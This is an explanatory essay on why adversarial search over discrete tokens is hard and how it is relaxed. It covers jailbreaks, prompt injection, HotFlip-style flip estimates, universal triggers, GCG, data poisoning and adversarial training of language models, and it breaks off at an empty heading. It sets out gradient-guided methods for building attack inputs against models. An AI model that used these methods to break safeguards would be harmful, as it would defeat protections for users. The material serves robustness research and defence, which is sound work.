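# Why adversarial search over discrete tokens is hard, and how it is relaxed

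## The search problem

Adversarial search means looking for the input on which a machine-learning model behaves worst. Attackers use it to break models, testers use it to measure how badly a model can fail, and developers use it to train models on hard inputs before attackers find them. The search is routine on image classifiers but slow, computationally demanding and unreliable on language models. Much of the difficulty comes from the form of the input rather than from grammar or meaning. Text is made of whole symbols from a fixed list, with no intermediate values between them.

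A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in a web page, email or file, hoping that a model working for somebody else will follow it. Developers would like to train models against the strongest examples of both, but somebody has to find those examples first. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defence against prompt injection, describes the search over tokens as much harder than the search over pixels, and says this is why nobody had previously reported success with this kind of training against prompt injection.

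### Tokens, vectors and the attack objective

A token is a word, a piece of a word or a group of bytes that a language model processes as one item. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can process. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models have 151,936, according to *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025).

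Each token enters the model as a one-hot vector h, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. In a vocabulary of three, the second token is (0, 1, 0). The model multiplies h by its embedding matrix W, which has one column of real numbers per token. The product, e = Wh, is the token's column of W and is called its embedding. Everything after this step is arithmetic on real numbers, so the model can compute an output from any vector of the same length as e, even one that isn't any token's embedding.

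The attack objective J is the quantity the adversary tries to maximize. Against a classifier, it may be the probability of a wrong label. Against a language model, the adversary usually fixes a target continuation y, such as the opening words of a compliant answer, and sets J(x) = log p(y | x), the log-probability that the model continues the input x with y. The negative of J is the token-forcing loss. This J is only a proxy for harmful output, since a model can open with compliant words and then produce nothing harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it a "toy" objective in *Position*, an essay on why research into attacks on language models makes so little progress. Real safety properties depend on context and judgement, and nobody has a formal loss function for them, but the search is hard even for this simpler objective.

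### The min-max problem

Adversarial training owes its standard form to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The trainer looks for model weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is an input, y its correct label, L the training loss, δ a perturbation and S the set of perturbations open to the adversary. The part in brackets is the inner maximisation, the search for the worst input. Training must solve it again before each weight update, because an input that fools the old weights may do nothing to the new ones.

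The advantage of this form is that if the loss is small at the worst δ in S, it is small at every δ in S, including attacks that nobody has thought of. But if the maximisation stops at a mediocre δ, this guarantee does not cover any δ with a higher loss.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) writes out the form of adversarial training that Mazeika and colleagues introduced for language models in 2024 as a defence against jailbreaks. The inner search looks for the token sequence that makes a harmful reply most probable. The outer step then makes a safe reply to that sequence more probable and the harmful one less probable. The two steps therefore optimise different objectives, unlike in the image setting, as *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues,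 2024) points out. This slightly weakens the guarantee even if the search succeeds, because the input that makes the harmful reply most probable need not be the one with the highest training loss.

### Why the search works on images

An image is a list of numbers. Each small colour picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, has 3,072. S is usually a norm ball, the set of every δ whose entries are all at most some small ε in absolute value. A common value of ε is 8/255 of the brightness range, small enough that the picture looks the same to a person.

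In so small a region a straight-line approximation is a decent guide. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ

and the product g · δ is a sum with one term per number in the image. The terms do not interfere with each other. The best δ therefore moves every number by the full ε, up where its gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative, and the estimated gain is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. One backward pass through the network supplies all 3,072 entries at once. This is the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent, the stronger version, takes many smaller steps and pulls the point back into the ball whenever a step leaves it:

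x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(g) ]

with α the step size and Π the operation that returns a point to the ball.

Mądry and colleagues found that the starting point of a search had little effect on the loss it reached, even though a neural network's loss has many local maxima where the search could get stuck. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several test images. The maxima they reached were far apart, but the loss values were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They concede that some isolated and much higher maximum could exist, but gradient methods did not find one.

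### What goes wrong with text

Suppose an adversary controls 20 positions at the end of a prompt, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards. There are 32,000^20 possible sequences, or about 10^90. With the Qwen vocabulary, there are more than 10^103. Far fewer sequences can be reached by a swap, which replaces one token at one position. There are only 20 × 31,999 = 639,980 possible swaps. A machine that scored a thousand sequences a second could try them all in about eleven minutes, but in that time it would cover a negligible fraction of the full space.

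A swap's effect on J depends on the tokens around it, so a token that does nothing alone may matter a great deal next to another. If the effects were independent, those eleven minutes would be enough, because the adversary could pick the best token at each position separately and combine them.

Limiting the replacements for each word still leaves too many sentences to try them all. A substitution set is the finite list of replacements allowed at one position, such as a word and its synonyms. Twenty words with five options each, including the original, give 5^20 sentences, or about 9.5 × 10^13, which would take the same machine 3,000 years to try. The average film review in the IMDB dataset has 239 words, according to *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016). With five options per word, a review of that length would have about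 10^167 versions.

Limiting how many positions may change reduces the number of versions to search. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) include such a limit in their statement of the problem in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*. With at most four changes, the 20-word sentence has 1,316,401 versions, few enough for exhaustive search. Exhaustive search becomes infeasible again as the text and the limit grow, and Lei and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard.

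But the number of combinations cannot fully explain why searching over tokens is hard, because the image attack has far more combinations and is still easy. With brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, each of the image's 3,072 numbers can move by up to 8 steps either way. That gives 17 options per number and roughly 10^3780 images in the ball (fewer if some pixels are already near black or white), compared with 10^90 for the token search.

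Direct evidence also comes from text. Skapars and colleagues used an algorithm to recover unknown inputs from a model's outputs, and because they knew the correct inputs, they could count its failures. On a 33-million-parameter model, it recovered every input of up to three random tokens. At ten tokens, with about 10^47 candidates, it recovered 13.6% of inputs in at most 100,000 steps. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it recovered none of the ten-token inputs. Success fell steeply with length, but much more slowly than the number of candidates grew, presumably because the algorithm could follow gradients.

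Following the gradient does not lead to a token. When tokens are represented as one-hot vectors, any two are a Euclidean distance of √2 apart, so a ball around a token contains only that token if its radius is less than √2, and the entire vocabulary otherwise. No radius picks out just a few nearby tokens. Miyato and colleagues observed in 2016 that one-hot vectors allow no infinitesimal change, and applied their perturbations to the embeddings instead.

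Embeddings, unlike tokens, allow small changes, and a backward pass yields a gradient for them. But a small step along that gradient generally ends at a vector that belongs to no token, and a point halfway between the embeddings of two words is not an intermediate word. To produce real text, the adversary must move to another token's embedding, while the gradient describes only the area close to the current one. The adversary can still use the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap at once, but this extrapolates a local slope over a long distance. Lei and colleagues note that even synonyms may be far apart in embedding space.

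The constraint poses a separate difficulty. For images, the norm ball stands in for the requirement that the picture still shows the same thing, and everyone can use the same ε. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) states the image problem as maximising J(x′) subject to ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, and the discrete problem as maximising J(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ γ. The two have the same form, but the user has to supply d, and for text d must somehow measure a change of meaning.

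Jailbreaks have no limit on how far the attacker can change the input. In image research, the attacker has to stay near the original, because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog changes the correct answer. A model should refuse to produce harmful content whatever the input looks like, and Rando and colleagues conclude that no meaningful bound exists. Researchers pick limits such as "20 extra tokens" so that they can run and compare experiments, but a real attacker has no reason to respect those limits.

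### Searching too little and searching too much

Exact search is infeasible, so practical methods search a different set. Let X denote the set of allowed token sequences and J* the maximum value of J over X.

One option is to search only part of X, as greedy swapping, random sampling, fixed attack templates and human testers do. Every value found this way belongs to an actual token sequence, so any successful attack is real. But a search that finds no attack proves very little, because the worst input may be among the sequences it never tried.

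Meta-SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, shows how large the error can be. Its developers trained it on injections from a fixed template and reported single-digit attack success rates against static attacks. Chen and colleagues report a rate above 95% under the strongest attacks that adapt to the defence. Their own training pipeline searches harder for injections and keeps the best of 240 attempts, though these are still a tiny subset of the possible injections. Together with a new loss function, this search reduced the highest success rate among three adaptive attacks to 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign.

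The other option is to search a larger set that contains X. A relaxation replaces the discrete choice of tokens with a continuous one that gradients can optimise. One common relaxation lets the adversary blend tokens. At each position, the adversary gives every token in the vocabulary a non-negative weight, and the weights sum to 1. The set of all such weightings is the probability simplex, and its corners are the one-hot vectors. Multiplying a weighting by the embedding matrix gives a weighted average of the token embeddings. The set of all these averages is the convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest convex set that contains them.

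Write R for the relaxed set. Since R contains every sequence in X, the maximum over R is at least J*. If even the relaxed maximum is harmless, then so is every real text in X, and the defender has a proof. If it is high, the defender has learned much less, because the maximum may sit at a blend that no text attains. The relaxation gap measures this looseness:

relaxation gap = (max of J over R) − J*

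It is zero when some real token sequence does as well as the best relaxed point.

An attacker who uses a relaxation has to turn the solution back into tokens. This step is rounding. It may take the token with the largest weight at each position, or the token whose embedding lies nearest. If the rounded sequence is a member of X, J* lies between two numbers:

J(rounded sequence) ≤ J* ≤ max of J over R

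The difference between the relaxed optimum and the rounded sequence's value is the relaxation gap plus the amount by which the rounded sequence falls short of J*. Working out how much each contributes requires knowing J*.

Rounding an optimised embedding to real tokens can make an attack fail. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an embedding that researchers optimised to disrupt a reasoning model. When they projected it onto real tokens, the error was typically larger than the attack could tolerate, and the attack stopped working.

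The upper bound requires either the global maximum of the relaxed problem or a proven ceiling above it. Gradient ascent on a neural network provides neither. It returns a local maximum, which could lie below J*. Mądry and Kolter's NeurIPS tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, sorts methods for the inner problem into local search (which gives lower bounds), exact combinatorial optimisation, and convex relaxation (which gives upper bounds). Exact optimisation is too slow to repeat inside a training loop.

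A continuous region does not always contain X. A popular shortcut for training language models, the embedding ball, lets the adversary shift each token's embedding by up to a small distance ε. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average size of an embedding. A ball this small is not guaranteed to contain another token's embedding. Many jailbreak attacks also append tokens, and shifting the existing embeddings cannot make a prompt longer. The embedding ball is therefore neither a subset nor a superset of the text attacks, so neither kind of bound applies.

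The embedding ball is appealing because it is faster to search. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes per adversarial example for R2D2, the discrete method of Mazeika and colleagues, and 10 of each for their own method. A weight update took 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the embedding ball, though the R2D2 batch was four times as large.

Miyato and colleagues did not claim that robustness inside the ball would carry over to real text. They argued that a perturbed embedding maps to no word and that an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer, so they offered the method only as a way to train better classifiers. Later results are more encouraging. Xhonneux and colleagues tested 40 harmful requests using PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites prompts against another. PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against the R2D2 model and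 10% of the time against its counterpart with embedding-ball training. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under discrete ones, but their p-value of 0.0075 fits a sample of about four models, which is weak evidence for using one loss as a proxy for the other.

Fu and Wang offer a theoretical reason for the carry-over. They prove, for a simplified transformer that learns linear regression, that training with a larger embedding ball tightens a bound on the error under attack. But the original inputs in their model are vectors of real numbers that the attacker can shift continuously, so the model leaves out the jump from one token to another, which is what makes text difficult. Some developers hedge by training on both continuous and discrete attacks; *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026)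 cites the 2025 method MixAT as an example.

### A three-token example

A toy problem lets us check a search method by hand. It has one position and a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, whose embeddings are the numbers 0, 1 and 4. The attack objective is J(z) = z(4 − z), where z is the embedding at that position.

| Token | Embedding z | J(z) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 0 |

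B is the best token, so J* = 3.

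## Gradient-guided token flips, 2016 to 2020

In the three-token example, the slope of J at token A is 4, so J rises as z increases. But no token lies just above A, so the adversary has to jump to B or C, and the slope doesn't indicate how far to go. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers worked out how to use gradients to choose among whole tokens.

### Matching the sign of the gradient

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) attacked a film-review classifier. The classifier was a recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time and carries a running state from each word to the next. Its dictionary had 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. The researchers differentiated the output with respect to the embeddings of the words in the review, which gave 128 gradient entries per word.

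Only 10,000 embeddings corresponded to dictionary words, so the attack could not simply follow the gradient. Instead, it replaced the original word with one that lay in roughly the right direction. For each candidate, it checked only whether each of the 128 coordinates was above or below the original's, and it chose the word whose signs best matched the desired direction. It repeated this at other positions until the predicted class changed.

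The attack changed the classifier's prediction on all 2,000 training reviews, replacing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. The classifier was an easy target, though. It labeled all its training reviews correctly but only 78.21% of unseen ones, and the method did nothing to preserve a review's meaning. In one example, the attack put a word of high praise at the start of a negative review.

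Matching signs also discards useful information, because a large gradient entry counts no more than a tiny one and a distant word can match as well as a near one. In the three-token example, B and C both lie above A, so they match equally well.

### The flip estimate

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used the sizes of the gradient's entries as well as their signs. They attacked a news classifier whose tokens are single characters. They called a swap a "flip", and their formula for scoring flips is the basis of most later gradient-guided attacks on text.

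Hold every position fixed except position i, where the current token is u. Let g be the gradient of J with respect to the embedding at that position. The straight-line approximation that works for images then gives the gain from replacing u with v:

J(e_v) − J(e_u) ≈ (e_v − e_u) · g

Here the vocabulary fixes the length of the perturbation, e_v − e_u.

HotFlip uses one-hot vectors instead of embeddings. It represents a flip from u to v as a vector with −1 at u, 1 at v and 0 elsewhere. The estimated gain is the dot product of this vector with the token gradient, the derivative of J with respect to the one-hot entries. This gives the same result as using embeddings. Since e = Wh, the chain rule gives the token gradient as Wᵀg, whose entry for token v is e_v · g. The estimated gain is therefore the entry for v minus the entry for u, or (e_v − e_u) · g.

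One backward pass gives g at every position. Multiplying by Wᵀ then gives one number for each token at each position. In the earlier example of 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, these numbers are enough to estimate the gain from each of the 639,980 possible swaps.

Subtracting the entry for u doesn't change the ranking of candidates at one position, so some later methods skip this step. The subtraction matters when comparing swaps at different positions, because each position has its own current token.

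HotFlip also treats insertions and deletions as chains of flips. Inserting a character, for example, shifts the rest of the word one place to the right, so HotFlip adds up the estimates for each flip. It then divides the total by √(2N), where N is the number of flips, to correct for the greater length of the combined vector.

### How far off the estimate can be

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from u to v. To bound the error, write d = e_v − e_u and suppose that the gradient of J changes by at most β per unit of distance along the line between the two embeddings. The true gain is the integral of the slope along that line:

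J(e_v) − J(e_u) = ∫₀¹ ∇J(e_u + s·d) · d ds

The estimate uses the gradient at s = 0 throughout. At any other s, the gradient differs from it by at most βs‖d‖, so the integrand is off by at most βs‖d‖². Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

|true gain − estimated gain| ≤ (β/2) ‖e_v − e_u‖²

The possible error grows with the square of the distance, while the estimate is at most ‖g‖ times the distance. For a token further away than 2‖g‖/β, the bound cannot guarantee that a promising swap increases J. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound. The bound also requires a smooth J, and a ReLU network has no finite β because its output has kinks.

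In the three-token example, the slope is 4 − 2z, so β = 2 and the bound is simply the squared distance. Starting from A:

| Swap | Estimated gain | True gain | Error | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A to C | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

C has a much higher estimate than B, but swapping to it does not increase J. J rises until z = 2 and then falls back to zero at z = 4, and the slope at A gives no information about the fall. The errors equal the bound because this J has constant curvature. Subtracting the bound from each estimate would give 3 for B and 0 for C, correctly identifying B as the better swap, but a useful value of β is rarely available for a deep network.

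*On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) provided some early evidence on real models. For every word in a set of German test sentences, the researchers applied the flip with the largest estimated increase in loss. They then compared the total estimate for each sentence with the actual increase. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 means identical order, and the estimates were less spread out than the true increases. They concluded that the estimate was good enough for ranking edits.

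The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. An attacker has to rank the possible swaps within one sentence, but the 0.61 correlation is across different sentences. Longer sentences have more flips, which could increase both totals and raise the correlation.

Their comparison with random edits is more direct. They scored translations of the edited text by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, so a lower score means a stronger attack. On German, gradient-guided flips reduced BLEU to 4.50, while random flips reduced it to 6.87. When the edit swapped two neighbouring characters, random choice did slightly better, reaching 4.74 against 4.94 for gradient-guided choice. Gradients seem to help most when there are many possible edits, and there are few ways to swap neighbours.

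### Rescoring the best candidates

The standard fix uses the estimate only to draw up a shortlist. The adversary takes the k tokens with the highest estimates, runs the model on each, and keeps the one with the highest true J. With k = 2, the shortlist at A contains C and B. C's true gain is 0 and B's is 3, so the search moves to B, the best token.

Exact evaluation also stops the search from leaving B again, if the adversary accepts only swaps that actually increase J. The slope at B is 2 and C is 3 away, so the estimated gain from moving to C is 6, but the true gain is −3.

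He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, arrived at this method after a relaxation failed. They wanted inputs that would make a dialogue model produce a chosen reply. They first optimised the one-hot vectors as if they were continuous, with a penalty that pushed most entries towards zero. This found relaxed inputs for 63.4% of 500 ordinary replies, but none of them worked after they rounded each vector to the token with the largest entry.

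They then kept the search on real tokens at every step. Their algorithm goes through the input one position at a time, takes the 100 words with the highest token-gradient entries (about 1% of the vocabulary), and computes the exact loss for each. It accepts a word only if the loss falls, and it stops when a full sweep brings no improvement. Since the result depends on the starting point, they ran the algorithm from ten random inputs and kept the best one.

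Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a short sequence that causes the same error when attached to any input in a dataset. They started from a repeated filler word, averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, and shortlisted 20 to 100 candidates per position, depending on the task. Scoring the whole vocabulary at one position took less computation than a forward pass through any of their models. They report that computing the exact loss for more candidates "greatly improves results".

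They also tried taking a small step along the gradient and then moving to the nearest token embedding, which is closer to the image attack but converged more slowly. The three-token example suggests one reason. A step from 0 to 0.4 ends nearer to A than to B, so rounding returns the search to where it started. A step long enough to pass 2.5 is rounded to C.

Three trigger words cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. On a task where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, single words cut accuracy on the "follows" examples from about 90% to below 2% in three models, including one not used in the search. These drops may be due more to the classifiers than to the search. Most of the words were strongly associated with one label in the training data, so the classifiers had learned a shortcut that even a weak search might find.

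Wallace and colleagues also restarted the search from several random triggers and reached similar losses each time, as Mądry and colleagues had with images. Many triggers therefore seem to work about equally well.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same procedure to find prompts that bring out what a model has learned, rather than to attack it. The models were BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in missing words. AutoPrompt adds a few tokens to the input and adjusts them to make the correct answer more probable. At each step, it uses one batch of examples to shortlist k replacements for one of these tokens, then runs the model on another batch to choose among them.

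On sentiment classification, AutoPrompt's prompts raised BERT's accuracy from 63.2% with a handwritten prompt to 82.3%, and RoBERTa's from 85.2% to 91.4%. On a test of factual knowledge, they led BERT to the right answer 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier method that used a single prompt per relation. Shin and colleagues describe such results as a lower bound on what a model knows. In preliminary tests on paraphrase and entailment, neither handwritten nor automatic prompts did much better than chance, but they decline to conclude from this that BERT lacks the knowledge. Similarly, a failed attack doesn't show that a model is robust. Shin and colleagues also acknowledge that their greedy search is sometimes brittle.

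In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) designed training examples that would corrupt a model trained on them. They kept the 50 candidate tokens with the best estimates at each position and computed the adversary's loss for each one, because the linear approximation "may be loose" and the token with the best estimate may not be the best token. These losses were still approximate, since they came from a model after one simulated training step, and a real victim would train for many steps.

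Testing a shortlist of 50 tokens at each of 20 positions takes 1,000 forward passes, compared with 639,980 for testing every possible single-token swap. AutoPrompt needs even fewer passes per step because it considers only one position at a time. GCG, the attack on chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), uses the same token gradient but samples its candidates from all positions.

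Rescoring fails when the best token is missing from the shortlist. Suppose the three-token vocabulary also had 50 tokens with embeddings just above 4. For a flip from A, each would have an estimated gain above 16 but a true gain below zero. These tokens and C would all rank above B, putting it 52nd, so a search with k = 50 would test 50 tokens without finding an improvement.

Statisticians also combine gradient estimates with exact checks to draw samples from discrete distributions. *Oops I Took A Gradient* (2021) uses one gradient to estimate the effect of each possible single change, then uses those estimates to propose a change. A standard accept-or-reject test, which uses the true probabilities, corrects for errors in the estimates. The gradient replaces a separate evaluation of the function for each possible change, as *Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces* (2022) explains.

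### Several swaps together

Most attacks need more than one swap, and adding up the estimates for separate swaps can be badly wrong. For two positions, with changes d₁ and d₂ in their embeddings, the gain to second order is

g₁·d₁ + g₂·d₂ + ½ d₁ᵀH₁₁d₁ + ½ d₂ᵀH₂₂d₂ + d₁ᵀH₁₂d₂

where the H matrices hold the second derivatives of J. The first two terms are the flip estimates. The last term is the interaction, and it is zero unless both tokens change. Even an adversary who measured each swap's gain exactly and added the two results would miss it.

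Let z₁ and z₂ be the token embeddings at two positions, each either 0 or 1, and let J = z₁z₂. If both start at 0, both gradients are zero. Swapping either token alone leaves J at 0, but swapping both raises it to 1.

Interactions between tokens also appear in the trigger experiments. To attack question-answering models, Wallace and colleagues fixed a wrong answer and searched for words to put around it. Shuffling those words cut the success rate on "why" questions from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%, so that attack depended heavily on how the words were arranged. On "where" questions, the rate fell only from 42.9% to 34.8%.

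Applying several of the best-scoring flips at once, after a single backward pass, takes the least computation but ignores interactions between them. A greedy search makes one flip, recomputes the gradient on the changed text, and then picks the next. It takes earlier flips into account but cannot undo a bad first choice.

Beam search keeps several partial solutions alive. With a beam of width b and a budget of r flips, it works as follows:

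1. Run one forward and one backward pass on each text in the beam and estimate every possible next flip.
2. Score the extended sequences of flips and keep the best b.
3. Repeat until the attack succeeds or has used r flips.

This takes on the order of br forward passes and as many backward passes, where b is the beam width and r is the number of flips. Evaluating every flip exactly would take about brL|V| forward passes, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. With a beam width of 10, a limit of 20 flips, a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, the gradient method takes about 200 passes in each direction, while exact evaluation takes about 2.8 million forward passes.

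HotFlip scores a sequence of flips by summing the estimates for each flip, each computed on the text as it stood before that flip, so the errors accumulate. In the later translation work, Ebrahimi and colleagues instead added the estimate for the next flip to the true loss so far, which worked better. Only the newest flip then relies on an estimate, and the true loss needs no extra computation because the forward pass has already produced it.

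Beam search can still miss an interaction. In the z₁z₂ example, the first swap has an estimated gain of zero. If the beam keeps it, the new gradient gives the second swap an estimated gain of 1, and the search finds the pair. If other flips with small positive estimates fill the beam, the search drops the first swap and never reaches the second.

How much beam search helps depends on the task. Using a beam width of 10 and changing at most 10% of the characters, Ebrahimi and colleagues fooled the news classifier on more than 90% of test texts, even when they required it to assign at least 0.9 confidence to the wrong class. Greedy search did worse, especially when they required high confidence. Wallace and colleagues found that beam search gave little or no benefit against classifiers but a large one against question-answering models.

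Beam search was too slow for adversarial training. For the inner maximisation, HotFlip therefore applied all its top-scoring flips at once, up to 20% of the characters in a text. Ebrahimi and colleagues then attacked the trained models with the full beam search:

| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
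| Noise added to embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% |

In HotFlip's test, training on real flips worked better than training on embedding noise. Embedding noise worked better when Xhonneux and colleagues tested chatbots with PAIR, but the two tests measure different things. HotFlip tested its models against a stronger version of the attack they had trained on, whereas PAIR was unlike anything in either chatbot's training.

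Even the best HotFlip model failed more than two-thirds of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues blame this mainly on the search at test time being strictly stronger than the one in training. For translation, they kept the one-pass approach and applied the best edit to each word in parallel, which made training about three times slower than normal.

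## Why preserving meaning gives no simple distance limit

HotFlip's formula can rank "good" and "bad" as replacements for the same word, but it doesn't measure whether either one keeps the meaning of the sentence. An attack on a text classifier needs a separate rule for that, because if an attacker turns a favourable film review into a hostile one, the classifier should change its answer. Image researchers use the norm ball as their rule, but nothing as simple exists for text.

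### What a norm ball provides

The norm ball around an image lets everyone use the same ε, and it is also convex, so a blend of two allowed images is allowed too, and a search can move in a straight line between them without leaving the ball. Projection takes little computation because the algorithm can treat each brightness value separately. If a step takes a value outside the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, the algorithm sets it to the nearer end. The correct label rarely changes inside a small ball, so a successful attack has almost certainly exposed a mistake by the model.

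Compare "The doctor found no tumour" with two other sentences:

- "The doctor found a tumour"
- "According to the physician, the scan was clear of any growth"

The first alternative changes one word, which takes two character edits, and reverses the meaning. The second keeps the meaning but needs at least 34 edits, because it is 34 characters longer than the original. No value of ε allows the paraphrase while excluding the contradiction, because the paraphrase is farther from the original.

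The set of allowed sentences is also not convex, because no sentence lies halfway between two others. When a swap produces a forbidden sentence, projecting it onto the nearest allowed one generally requires another discrete search.

Two different texts are never indistinguishable in the way that two images can be, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out. They replace the single distance with a list of yes-or-no conditions, C₁ to Cₙ, on the original text x and the altered text x′. The attacker then searches the set

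X = { x′ : C₁(x, x′) = … = Cₙ(x, x′) = 1 }

The conditions cover meaning, grammar, overlap in characters, and whether a reader would suspect that someone altered the text. Which ones matter depends on the attack. A plagiarist trying to get past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, while people who download a pirated PDF may not care that someone has altered it. Preserving meaning can even be the wrong condition. For a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

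Discrete inputs don't always have this problem. Kuleshov and colleagues also attacked classifiers of DNA, which cells read in three-letter units called codons. Several codons can encode the same amino acid, so swapping one for another leaves the protein unchanged. Biologists have a complete table of these equivalent codons, but no such table exists for English synonyms. The researchers set the distance to zero for sequences related by such codon swaps and to infinity for all others. Their attack cut a recurrent network's accuracy at recognising mouse genes from 94.6% to 8.9%.

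### Substitutes for a distance in meaning

An edit-distance limit allows every text within k character insertions, deletions or substitutions of the original. A program can check this limit quickly, but the number of allowed texts grows exponentially with k. The limit suits attacks that misspell words, provided readers can still recognise them. A cap on the number of changed words is just as easy to check, but it allows "always" to replace "never", which changes the meaning, and rejects a full rewording even if the meaning stays the same.

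Synonym lists give each position its own set of substitutes, and the allowed texts are all the combinations. These texts are easy to search because an algorithm can check or repair each position separately, and later work builds convex hulls on the same structure. But synonym lists exclude any paraphrase that isn't a one-for-one swap, such as "not bad at all" for "good", and they allow words that are synonyms only in some other context.

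An attack called PWWS replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database that groups synonyms by sense, but it pools the synonyms from every sense. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, so "commend" would fit. The pool also includes "urge", which would not fit because it is a synonym for "recommend" in the sense of pushing for something. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 4,140 texts with which PWWS had fooled a BERT news classifier. Of 26,600 swapped words, only about 20% matched the sense of the original, and about 75% came from a different sense. These shares are approximate because software identified the senses.

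Embeddings can supply replacements without a dictionary. Ordinary word embeddings often place antonyms close together, because words such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts. Counter-fitting adjusts the embeddings afterwards, pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, draws candidates from a word's 50 nearest neighbours in such a space and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. For vectors u and v of length 1, separated by an angle θ,

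‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

so this threshold is the same as a Euclidean ball of radius 1 around the original word. The norm ball is back, but the attacker can use only the words that happen to lie inside it.

Counter-fitting was designed to separate synonyms from antonyms, and it does this well. Chiang and Lee measured how well cosine similarity between counter-fitted vectors separates synonyms in the right sense from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.980 against antonyms but only 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word it was 0.433, worse than chance. A higher similarity threshold therefore tends to favour "recommends" over "commend" as a replacement for "recommend", even though "recommends" makes the sentence ungrammatical.

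A sentence encoder turns a whole passage into one vector, and many attacks require the vectors of the original and altered texts to have a high cosine similarity. The encoder accounts for context, but the attacker has to run it on every candidate, and whether a swap is allowed at one position now depends on the swaps at other positions. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in news texts and found that the encoder barely separated antonyms from synonyms. Even when they substituted random common words, the similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or more, while attacks often set their threshold around 0.85 or lower. Strict thresholds, however, reject some swaps that readers accept.

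TextFooler also lets the text drift from the original. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found that it compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original. Its threshold of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees, so three swaps could in principle take the text up to 86 degrees away. When Hauser and colleagues kept the thresholds but compared every version with the original, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news articles and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews.

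Language models can check fluency. Kuleshov and colleagues required |log P(x′) − log P(x)| < γ₂, where P is the probability a language model assigns to the text. This constraint allows "The film was bad" as a replacement for "The film was good", and it can reject an accurate paraphrase that uses a rare word. They also limited the distance between the average word embeddings of the two texts. But an average ignores word order, so "Alice thanked Bob" and "Bob thanked Alice" are at distance zero and probably have similar likelihoods.

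### What human readers found

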